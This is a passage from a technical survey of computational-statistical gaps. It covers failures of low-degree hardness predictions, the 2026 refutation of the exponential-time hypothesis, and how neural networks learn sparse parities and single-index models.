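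Planted clique shows a similar discrepancy. Gamarnik and Zadik studied local search over sets of exactly k vertices, which changes the set slightly at each step to increase the number of links inside it. Their calculations indicate that an overlap gap obstructs this search until k is about n^(2/3). In the million-vertex graph, that is a clique of 10,000 vertices, ten times the computational threshold.

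Small changes to the search often remove the obstacle. If local search for a clique uses sets much larger than k, the predicted threshold falls to √n. In tensor PCA, an averaged form of gradient descent matches the best algorithms. Basic message passing also needs a stronger signal than spectral methods do, but a more elaborate version matches them. An unfavourable landscape is therefore a property of a particular search method, and a researcher who finds one should try another formulation before concluding that the problem is hard.

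The statistical query model overestimates how many samples tensor PCA needs, for a different reason. Estimating a matrix's top eigenvalue from separate noisy averages takes more samples than computing it directly from the data. Brennan and colleagues derived a lower bound that matches the best known algorithms, but actual query algorithms need more samples than this bound requires. Query algorithms also need quadratically more constraints than the best polynomial-time algorithms to solve random logic puzzles with a planted solution.

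Sum-of-squares can overestimate how hard detection is, because it attempts refutation, which is harder in some problems. Low-degree polynomials don't have this problem, and researchers can adapt them separately to detection, recovery, refutation and optimisation. Wein, who helped develop the method and acknowledges a likely bias, ranks it among the most reliable predictors for these problems. However, Gaussian elimination, an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm, can solve some problems that low-degree polynomials and all the other families predict to be hard.

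## Where predictions of hardness have proved wrong

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, disproves these predictions of hardness for systems of XOR equations. For example, a system might have 1,000 unknown bits and 2,000 equations. Each equation gives the XOR of a random selection of the bits, and the XOR is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Under the planted distribution, the right-hand sides come from a hidden assignment of the bits. Under the null distribution, they are fair coin flips.

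A low-degree polynomial combines only a few right-hand sides at a time. A combination carries information only if every unknown cancels on the left, which takes at least about 220 equations. Any smaller set of right-hand sides behaves exactly like coin flips, so polynomials of degree below about 220 have the same averages under both distributions.

Gaussian elimination combines equations until the unknowns cancel. Any 1,001 of the equations contain a combination that cancels, typically made up of about 500 equations. The right-hand sides of such a combination always add up to an even number on planted inputs, but only half the time on null inputs. The 2,000 equations provide about 1,000 independent checks like this, and a null input passes all of them with probability about 2^(−1000).

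### Algorithms that need exact data

This method fails with even a small amount of noise. If each right-hand side has a 1% chance of being wrong, a check on 500 equations passes with probability 50.002%, and 1,000 checks are too few to detect a bias that small. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the noisy problem.

The LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, finds short vectors in lattices and has the same weakness. Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna (2022), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, used it to find a hidden list of signs. Each sample is a point in d dimensions whose coordinate along one hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1, and whose coordinates in all other directions are Gaussian noise. The d lists of coordinates, one entry per sample, span a random subspace that contains a vector of signs. Low-degree polynomials need about d² samples to detect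 this vector, but LLL needs only d + 1.

With n = d + 1 samples, some weighted sum of the samples is zero, and ordinary algebra finds the weights w₁, …, wₙ. The same sum is zero along the hidden direction, so the unknown signs satisfy

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = 0.

For 100 samples there are about 10^30 sign patterns, and only the correct one and the same pattern with every sign flipped make the sum exactly zero. LLL is guaranteed to find the pattern in polynomial time if the weights are known to a number of binary digits of order n². With the 16 decimal digits of ordinary computer arithmetic, trillions of wrong patterns come just as close to zero.

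Low-degree polynomials usually keep working when a small part of the data is corrupted. As Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, this led researchers to hypothesize that no efficient noise-tolerant algorithm works where low-degree polynomials fail, at least for sufficiently symmetric problems. Gaussian elimination and LLL were no longer counterexamples, because they do not tolerate noise.

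### Hopkins's conjecture

Hopkins made the hypothesis precise in his doctoral thesis, *Statistical Inference and the Sum of Squares Method* (2018). For graphs, his conjecture has three conditions:

- **Independent null.** In the null distribution, each pair of vertices has a link with probability 1/2, independently of all other pairs.
- **Symmetry.** Renumbering the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
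- **Noise tolerance.** The test must still work after noise replaces each pair's entry in the planted graph, with a fixed probability ε, by a fresh coin flip.

Under the conjecture, if the advantage of polynomials of degree (log n)^(1+c) stays bounded for some c > 0, then no polynomial-time test achieves strong detection for any fixed ε > 0. A more general form predicts that detection requires a running time of about n^D if the advantage stays bounded up to degree D.

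If the null is independent, only the planted inputs contain hidden structure. Without independence, a test could look for a pattern in the null inputs that the planted ones lack. The symmetry condition prevents an algorithm from relying on a few special vertices whose positions it knows.

*Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2021) shows that the conjecture fails without symmetry. The paper uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can repair errors. In a suitable code, any small set of positions in a random codeword looks like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials can't distinguish the codeword from a random string. A fast decoder can, even if the codeword is slightly corrupted, because a random string is almost always far from every codeword. The decoder has to know which position is which, so it stops working if the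 positions are randomly renumbered.

They also refuted a version for real-valued data in which noise replaced only some of the entries. A single untouched real number can store a large amount of information in its digits. The repaired version adds a little noise to every entry.

Planted clique satisfies the first two conditions, but its hidden structure is noiseless, since every pair inside the clique has a link. The conjecture applies only to a noisy variant in which such pairs have a link with probability 1 − ε/2. An algorithm for the variant would also solve the original problem, because we can add the noise ourselves. But an algorithm for the original might fail on the variant, because it could depend on the clique being complete. Even if the conjecture were true, it would not rule out an efficient method that exploits this completeness, as Gaussian elimination exploits exact equations.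 Nobody has found such a method for cliques of smaller order than √n.

### A polynomial hidden in a graph

Buhai and colleagues found the first counterexample that meets all three conditions. Their planted graph contains about log n special vertices. Each ordinary vertex's links to the special ones encode, in binary, a point and the value of a hidden polynomial at that point. The construction uses a Reed–Solomon code, in which each codeword lists the values of one polynomial at many points.

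Each record has only about log n bits, so a small but useful share of the records survives the noise intact. List decoding works even when most of the values are wrong, because it returns a short list of polynomials that includes the right one. The special vertices and their order are not given, so the algorithm tries every ordered choice of vertices, which takes time n^(O(log n)), and runs a fast decoder on each.

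Polynomials of degree up to n^(1−O(ε)) cannot detect this structure. The general form of the conjecture therefore predicted a running time close to exponential in n, but the actual time is quasi-polynomial, n^(O(log n)). This does not contradict the polynomial-time form of the conjecture, because quasi-polynomial time is still more than polynomial.

If the data form a table whose rows and columns have separate labels, the same idea gives a polynomial-time test. Hopkins's conjecture does not cover such tables, but researchers routinely apply the low-degree method to them, for example in models of principal component analysis.

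Buhai and colleagues also constructed random matrices whose top eigenvalue reveals the planted structure, while polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) fail to detect it. Specialists had expected polynomials of degree around log n to match such simple spectral methods. The example does not contradict the conjecture, because the matrix entries are not independent under the null distribution.

The prediction can be proved when the symmetry is stronger. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) considers planted distributions that stay the same under any reordering of the input bits, not only under a renumbering of vertices. If low-degree polynomials fail there up to a sufficient degree, every test fails once noise is added, even with unlimited computing time. The only informative quantity in such an input is the number of 1s, which is easy to compute,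 so there is no room for a computational gap. The theorem therefore does not support the gaps predicted for graphs or tables of data.

### A cluster that polynomials miss

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a counterexample that doesn't use a code. A defender of the low-degree method can call counterexamples built from codes artificial, because codes are designed to hide information. In robust subspace recovery, a fraction α of the samples lies in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and the rest are spread over the whole space.

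In the simplest case, the subspace is just the origin. Under the null distribution, each sample is a list of n independent Gaussian numbers, all multiplied by one random Gaussian scale. Under the planted distribution, each sample is instead at the origin with probability α. For n = 10,000 and α = 1%, about 920 samples suffice for the construction, and about nine of them lie at the origin. To tell the two distributions apart, an algorithm only has to look for a cluster there, which takes time proportional to the size of the data.

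We can see why polynomials miss the cluster by calculating its effect on an average. Let f be a polynomial of degree k in one sample, with f = 0 at the origin. Planting lowers the size of its average by a fraction α. Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove that under the null distribution this average is at most about √k standard deviations from zero, so the shift is at most about α√k standard deviations. Over m samples, the squares of such shifts add up to at most about

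m·α²·k.

With α = n^(−c) and m = n^c·log n, this equals k·log n/n^c, which stays bounded until the degree k reaches about n^c/log n. The result depends on the random scale, because ordinary Gaussian samples in high dimensions all have nearly the same length, so a degree-2 polynomial would detect the samples at the origin.

The algorithm still works if noise shifts every point slightly or replaces some of the planted samples with null ones. The problem is also symmetric under rotation. But Hopkins's conjecture does not cover it, because the coordinates of a sample share one scale and so are not independent under the null distribution. The example shows that symmetry and noise tolerance alone are not enough to make a prediction of hardness reliable.

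A statistical query algorithm can solve the version with a cluster at the origin by estimating the fraction of samples near it. When the extra samples lie along an unknown line, no such query is obvious, and Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that statistical queries fail too. A direct search still works because it can check whether two samples point in almost the same or opposite directions.

### Noisy equations with a good decoder

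The hope that noise would make XOR equations hard has also failed for some systems. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems of equations that each involve k of N unknown bits, with random errors on the right-hand sides. Such a system is an expander if every fairly small set of its equations involves nearly as many different unknowns as possible.

Expansion makes low-degree polynomials fail because it keeps the unknowns in a set of equations from all cancelling. In t equations with k unknowns each, unknowns appear kt times in total. If more than kt/2 of them are different, at least one appears only once and cannot cancel, so the right-hand sides of the set look like coin flips. Low-degree sum-of-squares proofs also fail on expanders, and several researchers had proposed that expansion alone makes noisy equations hard.

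Błasiok and colleagues constructed near-optimal expanders for which the problem is easy. The algebraic structure of the equations turns the task into decoding a Reed–Muller code, in which each codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at every setting of its input bits. Their algorithm works even when a third of the right-hand sides are wrong. It runs in time polynomial in the number of equations, but it needs 2 to a power of order log² N of them, which grows faster than any fixed power of N. Under a standard conjecture about Reed–Muller codes, a polynomial number of equations is enough, though the permitted error rate then shrinks as N grows.

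The system of equations is fixed and known, so the example lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required. It still refutes a strong version of the belief that expansion implies hardness. The public-key encryption scheme of Ghosal and colleagues relies on a related assumption as well as planted clique. Błasiok and colleagues have not broken that scheme, because its equations use a larger number system than bits and a special family of graphs, but they treat their result as a warning about assumptions of this kind.

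### The polynomial-time conjecture fails

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Songtao Mao, 2026) refuted the remaining form of Hopkins's conjecture. Its planted graph meets all three conditions, but a test detects it in time of order n², proportional to the size of the input. The test uses Gaussian elimination, which the noise condition was supposed to exclude.

Each vertex has a hidden point of order log n bits, which polynomials of some fixed degree r ≥ 3 expand into a longer list of bits. A random function of two vertices' lists, linear in each list modulo 2, decides whether the vertices are linked. Mao chose the points so that no small group of lists adds up to zero. Any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) possible links therefore consists of independent coin flips, and polynomials in the links up to that degree have exactly the same averages on planted and null graphs.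 A final random renumbering of the vertices makes the planted distribution symmetric.

The test has four steps:

1. Take a number of anchor vertices of order log n, and about √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write its links to the anchors as a column of bits.
3. Extend each column with the products of its entries, up to a chosen number of entries per product.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether any of the extended columns add up to zero modulo 2. If so, answer "planted".

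In pure noise, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In a planted graph without noise, every entry in a column is a low-degree polynomial in the vertex's hidden point, and so is every product of a few entries. These polynomials span a space with fewer dimensions than there are columns, so the columns must be linearly dependent.

Noise would make Gaussian elimination fail on the whole graph, but each column here depends on only a few links. Suppose a million-vertex graph has 50 anchors and 1,000 columns, and noise replaces 1% of the entries. Each column has probability 0.99^50, or about 61%, of having no entries replaced, which leaves roughly 600 exact columns. For large enough n, there are more exact columns than dimensions in the space they lie in, so they remain linearly dependent whatever the damaged columns contain, and the test works without identifying which columns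 are exact.

The proof covers only small fixed noise rates, but that is enough to refute the conjecture, which ruled out success at every fixed rate. One limitation is that Mao has no polynomial-time way to generate the planted graphs without precomputed advice. He developed the proof with the help of ChatGPT models and used GPT-6 to reduce the running time to order n².

All the examples in the table tolerate noise, so they differ mainly in which of the other conditions they meet.

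| Counterexample | Independent null | Symmetric | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword with known positions | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Polynomial hidden in a graph | Yes | Yes | n^(O(log n)) |
| Matrix with a revealing top eigenvalue | No | Yes | Polynomial |
| Cluster at the origin | No | Yes | Polynomial |
| Noisy equations on an expander | Yes | No | Polynomial in the number of equations |
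| Mao's graph | Yes | Yes | Polynomial |

### Do natural problems still follow the predictions?

Defenders of the low-degree method reply that its predictions still hold for the problems people study. None of these counterexamples lowers the computational threshold for planted clique, sparse PCA or tensor PCA. In most of them, the researchers started from an algorithm and built a problem that it could solve. Buhai and colleagues still accept the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness, but call for using it more carefully. Jia and Vijayaraghavan describe the method as one of the most compelling available, despite the earlier counterexample.

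Nobody has defined "natural", which weakens this reply. Robust subspace recovery was an established problem with known fast algorithms before anyone compared it with low-degree predictions. Cryptographers had seriously proposed that noisy equations on expanders are hard to solve. Even hidden codewords occur in practice. The McEliece encryption scheme disguises an error-correcting code, and attackers have broken some variants by examining products of codewords, much as Mao's test does.

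Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but no one has found a suitable condition. Until someone does, a low-degree lower bound is most convincing when the hidden structure is plainly random, like the members of a planted clique. It is weaker evidence of hardness when the hidden structure follows algebraic rules or the null distribution has dependent entries.

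### The exponential-time hypothesis

The exponential-time hypothesis, a much older prediction of hardness, failed in October 2026. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it in 1999. It says that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(εn). Hundreds of results about other problems assumed it.

OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's algorithm, and the proof has been formalised in the proof checker Lean. Both algorithms do more than the hypothesis ruled out, since they count all the solutions of a formula. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the running time is 2 to a power of order

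n · log log n / √(log n).

This exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the hypothesis. But it still grows faster than n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99.

As reported, the new algorithms beat brute force only on astronomically large inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the faster of the two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

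The proven advantage of Anthropic's algorithm also appears only on enormous inputs. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proven bound beats those of the best earlier methods. For counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, that size is about 2^33858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower it to about 2^420, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT formulas, even the improved estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Better constants will not make the method practical, because Majdoddin also shows, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can gain an advantage on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

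Most results that relied on the hypothesis need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues replace it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, this is the conjecture that no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this. Many lower bounds still hold under it, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

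The disproof gives faster algorithms for some other worst-case problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set among them. A clique is an independent set in the graph with links and non-links swapped, so the largest clique in an arbitrary graph can now be found in time 2^(o(n)). This does not help with planted clique, where exhaustive search already takes only quasi-polynomial time. The gaps in planted clique and sparse PCA also do not depend on the hypothesis, which concerns worst-case inputs.

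The gap that Blanc and colleagues derived from NP-hardness is more vulnerable. Its sharp form assumes that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, and that assumption is now false if the puzzles are 3-SAT formulas. Assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis instead would probably preserve most of the gap, but someone would have to rework the proof.

The hypothesis failed by a narrow margin, and the planted clique conjecture could still hold after a similarly small algorithmic improvement. A fast algorithm for cliques of √n/log n vertices would be a breakthrough, but it would not refute the conjecture, which concerns cliques of n^(1/2−α) vertices for a fixed α > 0. Those cliques are smaller still when n is large.

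### If quantum computers could solve lattice problems

The gaps derived from lattice problems depend on a separate prediction that those problems are hard. A fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems would undermine these gaps to a degree that depends on which lattices it could handle. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which cryptographers use to make keys shorter and encryption faster. ML-KEM, the US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, is based on structured lattices, so a fast quantum algorithm for them could threaten its security.

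The lattice-based gaps described earlier, such as those for periodic neurons and halfspaces, are derived from the ordinary form of learning with errors, which has no such symmetry. These gaps also concern classical algorithms. A quantum algorithm limited to structured lattices would therefore not refute them, and it would have no known bearing on planted clique or on the hardness of sparse PCA derived from planted clique.

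A quantum algorithm for general lattices would matter more, because Regev's theorem supports the hardness of learning with errors only if quantum computers cannot solve the hardest lattice problems. Later versions of the theorem by Peikert and by Brakerski and colleagues would still support hardness for classical algorithms.

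## Gaps in learning functions from examples, and what neural networks do at them

In most machine learning, the learner receives labeled inputs and has to find the rule that produced the labels, rather than a hidden group or direction. This can be set up as a planted problem in which the inputs are random and the labels come from a hidden rule under the planted distribution and from coin flips under the null.

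The standard hard case is sparse parity. Each input consists of n random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of bits in a hidden set of k are 1. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a light bulb with n switches, k of which toggle the bulb regardless of how the others are set. The learner has to work out which k switches matter.

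### Few examples, many candidates

If 5 of 100 bits are relevant, there are 75,287,520 candidate rules. A wrong rule correctly predicts the label of a random example half the time, so each noiseless example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. About 26 examples carry enough information to determine the rule, though one wrong candidate still remains on average. With 33 examples, the chance that any remains is below 1%.

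A computer can check 75 million rules in about a second. When 20 of 1,000 bits are relevant, about 138 examples contain enough information to identify the rule, but there are about 3 × 10^41 candidate rules, far too many to check.

If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination avoids the search. It treats whether each bit is relevant as an unknown, so each example gives one XOR equation. Slightly more than n examples determine all the unknowns, and solving the equations takes time of order n³. The method needs about n examples, rather than about k log₂ n, because it does not use the fact that few bits matter.

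Elimination fails here too when labels are noisy, but the amount of data needed increases only modestly. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries about half as much information, so the minimum for the 100-bit problem rises from 26 examples to about 50. Exhaustive search still works if it keeps the rule that agrees with the most labels, and no known method is fundamentally better. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, report the common belief that noisy sparse parity takes n^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0, even at very low noise levels. Alekhnovich first stated this as a conjecture in 2003, and cryptographers have based several encryption schemes on it. If the rule may involve any number of bits, the problem is called learning parity with noise. Błasiok and colleagues note that researchers expect this problem to stay hard even with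 a subexponential number of examples.

As in sparse PCA, exhaustive search takes polynomial time when k is fixed, so there is a strict gap only if k grows with n. More examples of the same kind are not expected to close the gap, because the conjectured running time applies however many examples the learner has.

### Why gradients carry almost no signal

A neural network computes its output from weighted sums of its inputs, passed through simple nonlinear functions called neurons. Training by gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. This works well when a partly correct rule predicts better than a random one. In parity, however, a learner that uses four of the five relevant bits and one wrong bit predicts no better than chance.

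To see how little a gradient can reveal, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that a parity is the product of the relevant bits. Two different parities then have an average product of exactly zero over random inputs. With squared error, the change to a weight is proportional to the average of

(output − label) × q(x),

where q(x) measures how much the network's output on input x responds to that weight. Only the average of label × q(x) depends on the hidden rule. Call this average c_S when the relevant bits form the set S. Since the parities behave like perpendicular directions, the squares of all the c_S add up to at most the average of q(x)². If q(x) always lies between −1 and 1, this total is at most 1.

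The 75 million candidates have to share that total, so the typical c_S is at most about 1/8,700. An average over B examples has an error of about 1/√B, and at most B candidates can have a c_S larger than this. One weight in one training step can therefore reveal the rule only if it is one of about B candidates. A network with r weights, trained for T steps, can cover at most about r·T·B candidates, which gives the condition

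r · T · B ≥ (number of candidates) ≈ n^k / k!

up to a constant. If the product is much smaller, then for some parity the errors can hide the signal at every step, and training proceeds exactly as it would if the labels were random. This is the statistical-query bound for parity. Edelman and colleagues add luck as a fourth resource: a learner that needs to succeed in only one run out of a hundred can manage with a hundredth of the product.

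For 5 relevant bits among 100, a network with 10,000 weights and batches of 1,000 examples meets the bound in eight steps. For 20 relevant bits among 1,000, the same network would need about 3 × 10^34 steps.

The bound allows errors in the averages to be as unhelpful as possible. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from one or a few random examples, the errors are random. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that this difference matters. Abbe and Sandon had constructed an artificial network on which SGD does learn parities efficiently, because the training steps imitate another algorithm. The failure of standard networks on large parities is therefore partly an experimental finding. But Barzilai and Shamir also prove that ordinary SGD cannot train a two-layer network to learn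 certain periodic functions, a continuous relative of parity, with any polynomial number of examples.

In their account, the obstacle is that the error surface is too flat, not that it has misleading local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an extreme example with the parity of all n bits. Its tree-shaped model has no misleading local minima of minimum norm. From a half-learned state, the error can always be reduced, but only in proportion to the distance moved raised to the power n/2 or higher. For n = 100, a step of 0.1 would reduce the error by roughly 10^(−50).

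### How networks learn small parities

Networks do learn parity when n and k are small. Barak and colleagues explain how using a single neuron that starts with equal weights on all inputs and is active when the inputs sum to a positive number. The gradient for input i depends on the average of label × xᵢ over the examples that activate the neuron. This product contains k − 1 bits if input i is relevant, because xᵢ cancels, and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The sign of a sum is more strongly correlated with short products than with long ones, so relevant weights receive larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

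For 4 relevant bits among 101, the average push is 0.0004 on a relevant weight and 0.000012 on an irrelevant one. About 22 examples determine the rule, but even with 3 million, chance errors are as large as the push on a relevant weight. In general, for k relevant bits among n, that push is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits among n = 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples and several choices of starting weights and error measure. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tried. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also succeeded when batches contained at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k,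 though that power was larger for larger n. These problems are small enough that exhaustive search could check all 27,405 candidates in the hardest one almost instantly.

Accuracy typically stayed at chance for most of training and then rose suddenly. Several observations count against random search as the explanation, though the sudden rise looks like a lucky find. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it received. The relevant weights also grew steadily while accuracy was still at chance.

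When the network trained repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples, it often memorised them first and learned the rule much later. Researchers call this grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a modified gradient descent to shorten the delay and tests it on parities that depend on up to 4 bits, including a case with 2 relevant bits among 400.

### Trading width, data, time and luck

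The condition on r·T·B suggests that a learner short of one resource could make up for it with more of another. Edelman and colleagues proved that two-layer networks can make some of these trades. In their construction, each neuron starts connected to only s randomly chosen inputs. A neuron that happens to include all k relevant inputs has fewer irrelevant ones to rule out, so it can find the rule from about s^(k−1) examples rather than n^(k−1), ignoring other factors.

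With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 includes all the relevant inputs. Such a neuron needs on the order of 8,000 examples instead of a million. A wider network contains more of these neurons, so extra width can replace data. The full theorem requires a width of about (n/s)^k and multiplies the number of examples by a further n², though Edelman and colleagues say a modified training method would remove the n² factor.

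They then ran about 200,000 training experiments with networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. This contradicts the classical expectation that a larger model will overfit a small dataset. Connecting each neuron to only two inputs at the start improved results further. In some settings, more data lowered the success rate or slowed training.

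Similar changes helped on real data, in tests that Edelman and colleagues call preliminary. Across 16 standard tabular classification tasks, wider networks almost always did better, and sparse starting connections sometimes improved them further. Some of the networks beat carefully tuned random forests, a decision-tree method that usually does well on such data.

A network needs only about k neurons to represent a known parity, however many inputs there are. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that discovering the parity can require far more. Effective width is the number of substantially different functions the neurons compute, so near-duplicates add nothing. Under the paper's assumptions about how evidence accumulates during training, effective width multiplied by the number of fresh examples must reach about n^(k−1) for the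 network to find the parity.

The experiments with k = 3 fit the prediction that effective width, added up over training, grows as n². But they used at most 11 inputs, which allow only 165 candidate rules. Beyond a certain width, wider networks fitted their training data faster but didn't learn the real rule any sooner.

Paren (2026) returned to the effect of dataset size in *Sometimes less is more*, with more than 50,000 training runs. The parities in this study depend on half of their input bits. The table shows a Transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit parity. One set of runs had a limit of 10,000 training steps, while in the other the limit grew with the dataset so that the network could see each example about 320 times.

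| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Scaled steps: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

In principle, about 16 examples would determine this rule. With a fixed number of training steps, the Transformer's test accuracy was best with 8,000 examples, and with 80,000 it could not fit the training data. Training for ten times as many steps solved the problem, so the larger dataset had slowed learning but the rule was still learnable.

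Paren also compared Transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks. The perceptrons improved steadily with more data and learned a 22-bit parity from 80,000 examples. Transformers performed better with wrong labels but worse on long parities. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

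### One hidden direction

Single-index models replace the hidden bits with a hidden direction. Each input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends only on z, the position of x along an unknown direction. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) assume that the learner knows how labels depend on z and has to find only the direction. About d examples are enough for an exhaustive search over directions. The number of examples a fast method needs depends on two exponents.

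The information exponent ℓ is the degree of the first nonconstant Hermite polynomial in z that correlates with the label. Apart from scaling, the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and they are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The exponent is 1 if the label is z, 2 if it is |z|, and 3 if it is z³ − 3z.

As in tensor PCA, a random starting direction overlaps with the hidden one by only about 1/√d. The pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to the (ℓ − 1)th power of the overlap, so it starts at about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2). Detecting a pull of that size takes about d^(ℓ−1) examples, just as detecting the Fourier gap takes about n^(k−1). With d = 1,000 and the label z³ − 3z, for which ℓ = 3, the overlap is about 0.03, the pull is about 0.001, and SGD needs on the order of a million examples.

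Using the labels differently makes this problem much easier. A label is above 2 only if z is above 2, which happens for about 2.3% of inputs. The average of those inputs has a component of 2.37 along the hidden direction. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, about 228 labels exceed 2, and the average of their inputs has an overlap of about 0.75 with the hidden direction.

Standard training with squared error cannot do this directly, because it uses each label only by multiplying it by a function of the input. Methods with this restriction are called correlational. Damian and colleagues introduced the generative exponent g, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For z³ − 3z, g is 1. If the label is z times an independent Gaussian number, no correlational method finds anything, because the average label is zero for every z. Squaring the labels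 reveals a dependence on z², so g is 2.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last two columns are for d = 1,000.

| Method | Examples needed | Label z³ − 3z (ℓ = 3, g = 1) | A model with ℓ = g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best known fast methods | d^max(1, g/2) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| SGD with two steps per example | d^max(1, g−1) | 1,000 | 1 billion |
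| Best correlational methods | d^max(1, ℓ/2) | 32,000 | 1 million |
| SGD with one step per example | d^max(1, ℓ−1) | 1 million | 1 billion |

Damian and colleagues proved that fast statistical query algorithms need at least about d^(g/2) examples, and that low-degree polynomials face the same limit when detecting whether the labels depend on the inputs. They also gave an efficient algorithm that needs only about this many. The evidence therefore points to a gap whenever g is above 2, and they constructed smooth functions with every possible value of g. Exact data can be an exception, as with noiseless XOR equations. If the label is exactly |z|, lattice methods reach the statistical threshold, but if the label is noisy, fast methods seem to need a constant factor more examples.

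The rows for SGD show that a small change to training can greatly change how many examples are needed. If SGD takes two steps on the same example, the first step changes the weights in proportion to the label, so the second step depends on powers of the label, which in effect transforms it. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that this works only if the learning rate of the first step is large enough. With a small rate, the transformed part is too weak, and SGD needs as many examples as it would without reusing them. They got a similar benefit without reusing examples by training the two layers of the network at different rates.

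*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives gradient-based training methods that match the statistical-query limit. If the hidden direction has only k nonzero entries, with k well below √d, about k^g examples are enough. These methods perturb the weights and share gradients between neurons, so they differ from ordinary training. Barzilai and Shamir proved that a broad range of networks trained by ordinary SGD, with one step per example, needs about d^(ℓ−1) examples when ℓ is at least 2. Earlier proofs had covered only modified versions of SGD or relied on statistical queries.

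### Easy parts that lead to hard ones

The difficulty of a rule also depends on whether its simpler parts affect the label on their own. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden inputs, each +1 or −1:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions depend on four of the d inputs and in principle need similar amounts of data. The first is an ordinary parity, which SGD is expected to learn in about d³ steps. The second is a staircase function, for which about d steps are enough. Its first term, z₁, correlates with the labels, so the network soon learns it. The term z₁z₂ then makes z₂ easy to learn, and the remaining inputs follow in the same way.

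Abbe and colleagues call the largest jump in such a sequence the leap. They order the terms so that each adds as few new inputs as possible to those already found, and the leap is the largest number that any term adds. It is 4 for the parity and 1 for the staircase. They conjecture that ordinary networks learn a function of leap L in about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, apart from rare functions whose coefficients happen to cancel. For Gaussian inputs, a single-index model with information exponent ℓ has leap ℓ, so the conjecture agrees with the table's figure for SGD.

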